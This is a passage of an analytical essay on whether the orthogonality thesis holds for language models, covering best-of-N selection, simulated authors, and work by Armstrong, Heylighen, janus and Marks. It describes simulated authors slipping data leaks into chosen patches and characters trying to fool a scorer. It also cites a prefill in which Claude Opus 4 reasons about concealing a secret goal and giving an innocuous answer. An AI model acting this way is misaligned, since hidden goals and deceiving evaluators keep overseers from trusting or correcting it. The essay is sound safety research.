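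Longer plans make this much worse. If a plan has 20 steps and the model takes the wanted step half the time at each point, it writes the whole plan about once in a million tries. With 40 steps, it does so about once in a trillion. If a scorer could pick out each correct step as the model wrote it, each step would need only two draws on average. The 20-step plan would then take about 40 short draws, or about as much text as two complete plans. But the scorer would have to identify which early steps lead to the result, which is a large part of planning.

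Post-training can make a model almost never produce some plans. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without the usual dialogue formatting. The model always changed the subject immediately, so a scorer selecting for the instructions would have found none among the samples. Such results can't prove that the probability of a different answer is zero, since even after 1,000 in a row the true rate could still be about 0.3%.

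We can't avoid all this by using a neutral source of candidates, as a calculation in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) shows. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts. Such a source would make each of them equally likely, so practically every sample would be gibberish, and no scorer could find a working patch among them. A language model is useful because it is far more likely to produce the kinds of text that people write. The same bias makes some ends easy to pursue and others very hard.

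So a language model isn't the neutral planner of the first premise. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. The saboteur's agent could exist, even though drawing a million samples per bug would take a lot of compute.

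In *orthogonality is expensive*, the blogger Beren distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Orthogonality in design means that we can build an AI for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Swapping scorers on a fixed model is an attempt at runtime orthogonality, whereas Bostrom's thesis requires only orthogonality in design.

Beren's example of clean separation is a system with an independent world model, planner and reward function. Such a system has to search for a plan each time. The alternative is to learn, during training, a function that goes straight from situation to action. Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* puts language models in this second group. A commuter who has driven to the same office for years gets there without thinking, but that habit doesn't help her find the airport, as a map would.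 A language model has a vast number of such habits, and best-of-N adds a small search on top of them.

According to a summary of *orthogonality is expensive*, a system that learns habits also needn't learn about features of the world that don't affect its reward. Full generality takes too many resources, so full orthogonality is one extreme of a trade-off rather than the normal case. This explains why the saboteur would do better to retrain the model than to keep sampling. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes security holes common in the samples. This changes the planner as well as the goal, so the second premise fails for this system, but the conclusion may still hold for another reason.

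### When the chosen plan serves two aims

The online shop's patch gives a different reason to doubt the second premise. We chose the patch for speed, but the plan also included its author's own goal.

Whether a better scorer or more samples would fix this depends on what the scorer gets better at. Suppose that authors who leak the figures write 10% of the patches, and that half of their patches make the checkout fast, compared with only 10% of the other authors' patches.

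| What the scorer does | Leaky authors' share of the patches that pass |
|---|---|
| Times patches badly, passing 60% of fast ones and 40% of slow ones | 11.7% |
| Times patches accurately and passes only fast ones | 35.7% |
| Times patches accurately and also catches nine leaks in ten | 5.3% |

Improving the timer tripled the share of chosen patches written by leaky authors, because those authors were better at the task. Adding a check for leaks cut their share to about half of what it was without selection. Drawing more samples strengthens whichever effect the scorer has. With only the accurate timer, leaky authors write 10% of the chosen patches if we draw one sample and 33% if we draw 16. With the check for leaks added, their share falls towards 5.3% as we draw more samples.

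Armstrong's deeper reply is that the planner can have aims of its own. He imagines someone with a gun to their head. Their own aim is to stay alive, but they put all their ability into what the gunman wants, and the gun doesn't make them any less intelligent. A single AI could contain both a gunman and a captive. The gunman part could be quite simple, since it only has to check whether its goals are being met and punish or erase the other part if they aren't. Armstrong compares this to employees who write press releases they disagree with for the pay.

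This argument supports orthogonality without removing the characters, but it depends on an incentive that best-of-N usually lacks. A hostage knows what the gunman wants, while the simulated characters who write 16 patches may know nothing about the scorer, which rejects 15 of the patches after they are finished. If the prompt describes the scorer, a character can try to satisfy it, which brings the system closer to Armstrong's design. A character who knows how the scorer works can also try to fool it. Armstrong discusses a similar problem, in which a committee of human-level AIs checks a superintelligence's actions. He thinks the check works unless the superintelligence is so far beyond human ability that it can trick any committee.

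We can use Armstrong's informal definition of a goal to decide whether the leak is a goal of the whole system. An agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as a goal. Suppose we run best-of-16 on the checkouts of 100 very different shops. If nearly all of them get faster, the system has speed as a goal. If nearly all of them also leak their sales figures, it has leaking as a goal too, although the scorer doesn't measure leaks. In the example above, about a third of the shops would have a patch from a leaky author, and it is unclear under this definition whether a result that occurs a third of the time is a goal.

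A system that speeds up checkouts and leaks figures is still a capable system with a goal, though not the goal we meant to give it. The author's aims are therefore a problem for the claim that we can freely replace a system's goals, but much less of a problem for the claim that a capable system can have strange goals.

### Competence and values in human text

Heylighen mainly objects that language models learn values and knowledge together, so the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to them. Authors usually write things their readers will accept as true and decent. A model that predicts such text will complete "Killing innocent people is" with something like "morally wrong". Heylighen thinks that if we asked it to design a system that maximises paperclip production, there would be zero probability of it suggesting human flesh as raw material.

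Heylighen also thinks these values make the model intelligent. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to sunspots, and then every way of removing each one. No computer could finish that list. People and language models avoid this search because they have learned what matters in a situation, and he counts this sense of relevance among their values.

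But knowing what matters for a task is different from being decent. A burglar studying a house needs an excellent sense of relevance, and so does a programmer hiding a security hole where reviewers won't look. An agent that insists on comparing every option faces an impossibly long list. Best-of-N compares only 16 options, from a model that has already learned which ones are worth writing down, and a saboteur can still pick the scorer.

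Human text also includes work by malicious people. Armstrong points out that gifted scientists have ranged from Darwin, whom he calls very humanitarian, to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed people with letter bombs. Characters who are both able and malicious may be rare in a model's samples because they are rare or well hidden in human text. That correlation in the text doesn't show that a mind can't combine ability with malice.

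Heylighen allows that a model might have picked up the idea of turning people into paperclips from commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent paperclip maker. Marks and colleagues report a similar case. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning so that it was already being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that nobody would detect this goal if it kept to general differences between AIs, and gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer.

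Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI. The opening left the model almost no natural way to continue except by stating a secret, and there was no sign that it would act on the goal it stated. Even so, the example shows that a model can draw characters with thoroughly inhuman goals from human text.

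Developers can also weaken the link between competence and values after pre-training. Fine-tuning on insecure code changed the moral ratings of Costa and Vicente's models with no detectable loss of knowledge, although one model became much less coherent. If values and knowledge were inseparable, the models should have lost knowledge too.

Some philosophers place their hopes in moral understanding instead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models understand morality well and are therefore less likely to exploit a badly worded request. This is a good reason to expect fewer crude mistakes. More generally, though, Bostrom argues that an agent could understand morality, and even feel motivated by it, but still act on a stronger desire.

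An author's decent values don't guarantee a harmless plan either. The filter Heylighen describes, which checks whether each step is plausible and decent, could let through the whole paperclip program from *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, because each line is something a programmer would ordinarily write.

### A predictor that can play any agent

Janus proposes a version of orthogonality for language models, called the prediction orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. For example, a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's moves can also learn to predict a beginner's blunders, but a model that can predict only beginners' moves can't simulate a grandmaster.

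Simulating different characters achieves orthogonality without a neutral planner whose objective can be swapped. When one network wrote both Linda and David, the preceding text determined whose aims it simulated, and nobody replaced an objective between her actions and his. Every plan still has an author with aims, but this doesn't undermine orthogonality, because goals vary with the author being simulated.

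Janus derives the thesis roughly as follows.

1. Agents with any combination of ability and goal are possible.
2. Any such agent is, in principle, predictable.
3. So a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, up to the limit of its own ability.

The first step in janus's argument is Bostrom's classical orthogonality thesis, and janus presents the new thesis as a corollary of it. The new thesis therefore can't serve as independent proof of the old one. If no highly capable agent could care only about paperclips, even a perfect predictor would have no such agent to predict, and the new thesis would fail too.

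Evidence from models could independently support orthogonality. For example, we could have a base model write the moves of two chess players with the same rating, one trying to win and the other trying to get checkmated. If the second player forced its own defeat as efficiently as the first forced a win, the model's skill would have carried over to a goal that almost nobody in its training data had. If the second player did badly, the reason might be a lack of examples rather than a link between skill and wanting to win.

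Existing evidence suggests that most language models don't fully use their abilities towards a goal they are given. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which compares what models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI could do with what they did when given a goal. Most of the models were reasonably good at estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one part of a larger task. The tests date from April 2025, and later models may do better.

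Prediction can also make a character's effective skill depend on its goals. Janus observes that ambitious villains in stories often fail through an act of overconfidence. Readers expect bad people to lose, so a model that continues such a story realistically will make the villain fail, even if the model contains the knowledge the villain needed to succeed. A prompt that reads like a technical report should weaken the effect, since people in reports don't fail because their motives are bad.

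The prediction orthogonality thesis is also a claim about pure predictors. Post-trained models no longer fit that description exactly, as the coin-flip test showed.

### Possible, built and likely

People who discuss orthogonality often conflate three claims: that agents with any goal are possible, that systems such as best-of-N are examples of them, and that the AI systems we train are likely to have arbitrary goals. The characters in language models affect each claim differently.

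The claim that almost any goal could be joined to any planner still holds, with some exceptions. Armstrong says the thesis is false taken literally, since an agent that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to write down couldn't function. Bostrom adds that a very simple system might not have room for a very complex goal. Outside such cases, anyone who denies the thesis has to accept some odd consequences. For some goal G, a human society that badly wanted an efficient machine with that goal would fail to build one even with a million years and enormous resources. An oracle would also be impossible, or would lose its ability to predict as soon as someone with the wrong goal asked it a question.

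These arguments don't depend on language models. They are weaker for machines that people could build than for machines in the abstract. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that people could build, but defends the more modest claim that high intelligence constrains their final goals very little. Nothing about simulated characters counts strongly against that claim, and the fine-tuning results somewhat support it.

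Best-of-N is a much weaker example of joining any goal to any planner than it first appears. We can direct one model towards different goals, such as readable patches or fast ones, by replacing only the scorer. This works when the model often writes good plans for each goal and the simulated authors' other aims don't affect the result. When those conditions don't hold, the system becomes less able as the goal becomes stranger, so ability and goal don't vary independently. The scorer also has to be able to tell good plans from bad ones. Armstrong's oracle would explain the consequences of each plan, while a test suite checks only what the people who wrote it thought of.

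A single choice among 16 patches is also too brief to count as pursuing a goal by Armstrong's definition, which requires similar outcomes from different starting positions. A system that selects repeatedly fits the definition better. A real example is the chatbot company that always sends the reply most likely to keep the user talking, where the goal came from the scorer. But that goal is an ordinary commercial one, and the model's characters could serve it without doing anything unusual.

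The claim that trained systems are likely to have arbitrary goals doesn't follow from the other two. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis to mean that training a system that is very good at reasoning from ends to means doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or dislike power. We can't infer from this how likely each goal is. Armstrong likewise says that designers will aim for a narrow set of goals, and that the thesis is mainly a warning to them not to rely on intelligence to produce good ones.

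Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach than one with human-like values. Language models seem to have reversed this, at least for behaviour. A model trained on human text produces characters with recognisably human concerns from the start, and developers would have to work hard to get a character that cared only about counting sand.

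The known failures also fall well short of arbitrary goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in new situations. A standard example is a simple game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. The paper, written in June 2026, finds no existing example close to the misgeneralisation needed for an AI to pursue a catastrophic goal. It adds that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

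That last point is weaker than it looks, because a model's stated view of an action doesn't always govern its behaviour, as *Shallow Beliefs* found with hacking. The lack of extreme examples so far is better evidence, but mainly about systems like those we already have. Armstrong also warns that if designers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, accidents and faulty methods might produce a wider range of goals.

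If the persona selection model is right, that range should mostly contain human failings. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment rather than from an alien goal such as counting grains of sand. They are less confident about systems trained on tasks that no human character performs, such as interpreting raw data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. Human text contains few characters a model could imitate in such work, so its goals would depend more on what the training rewarded.
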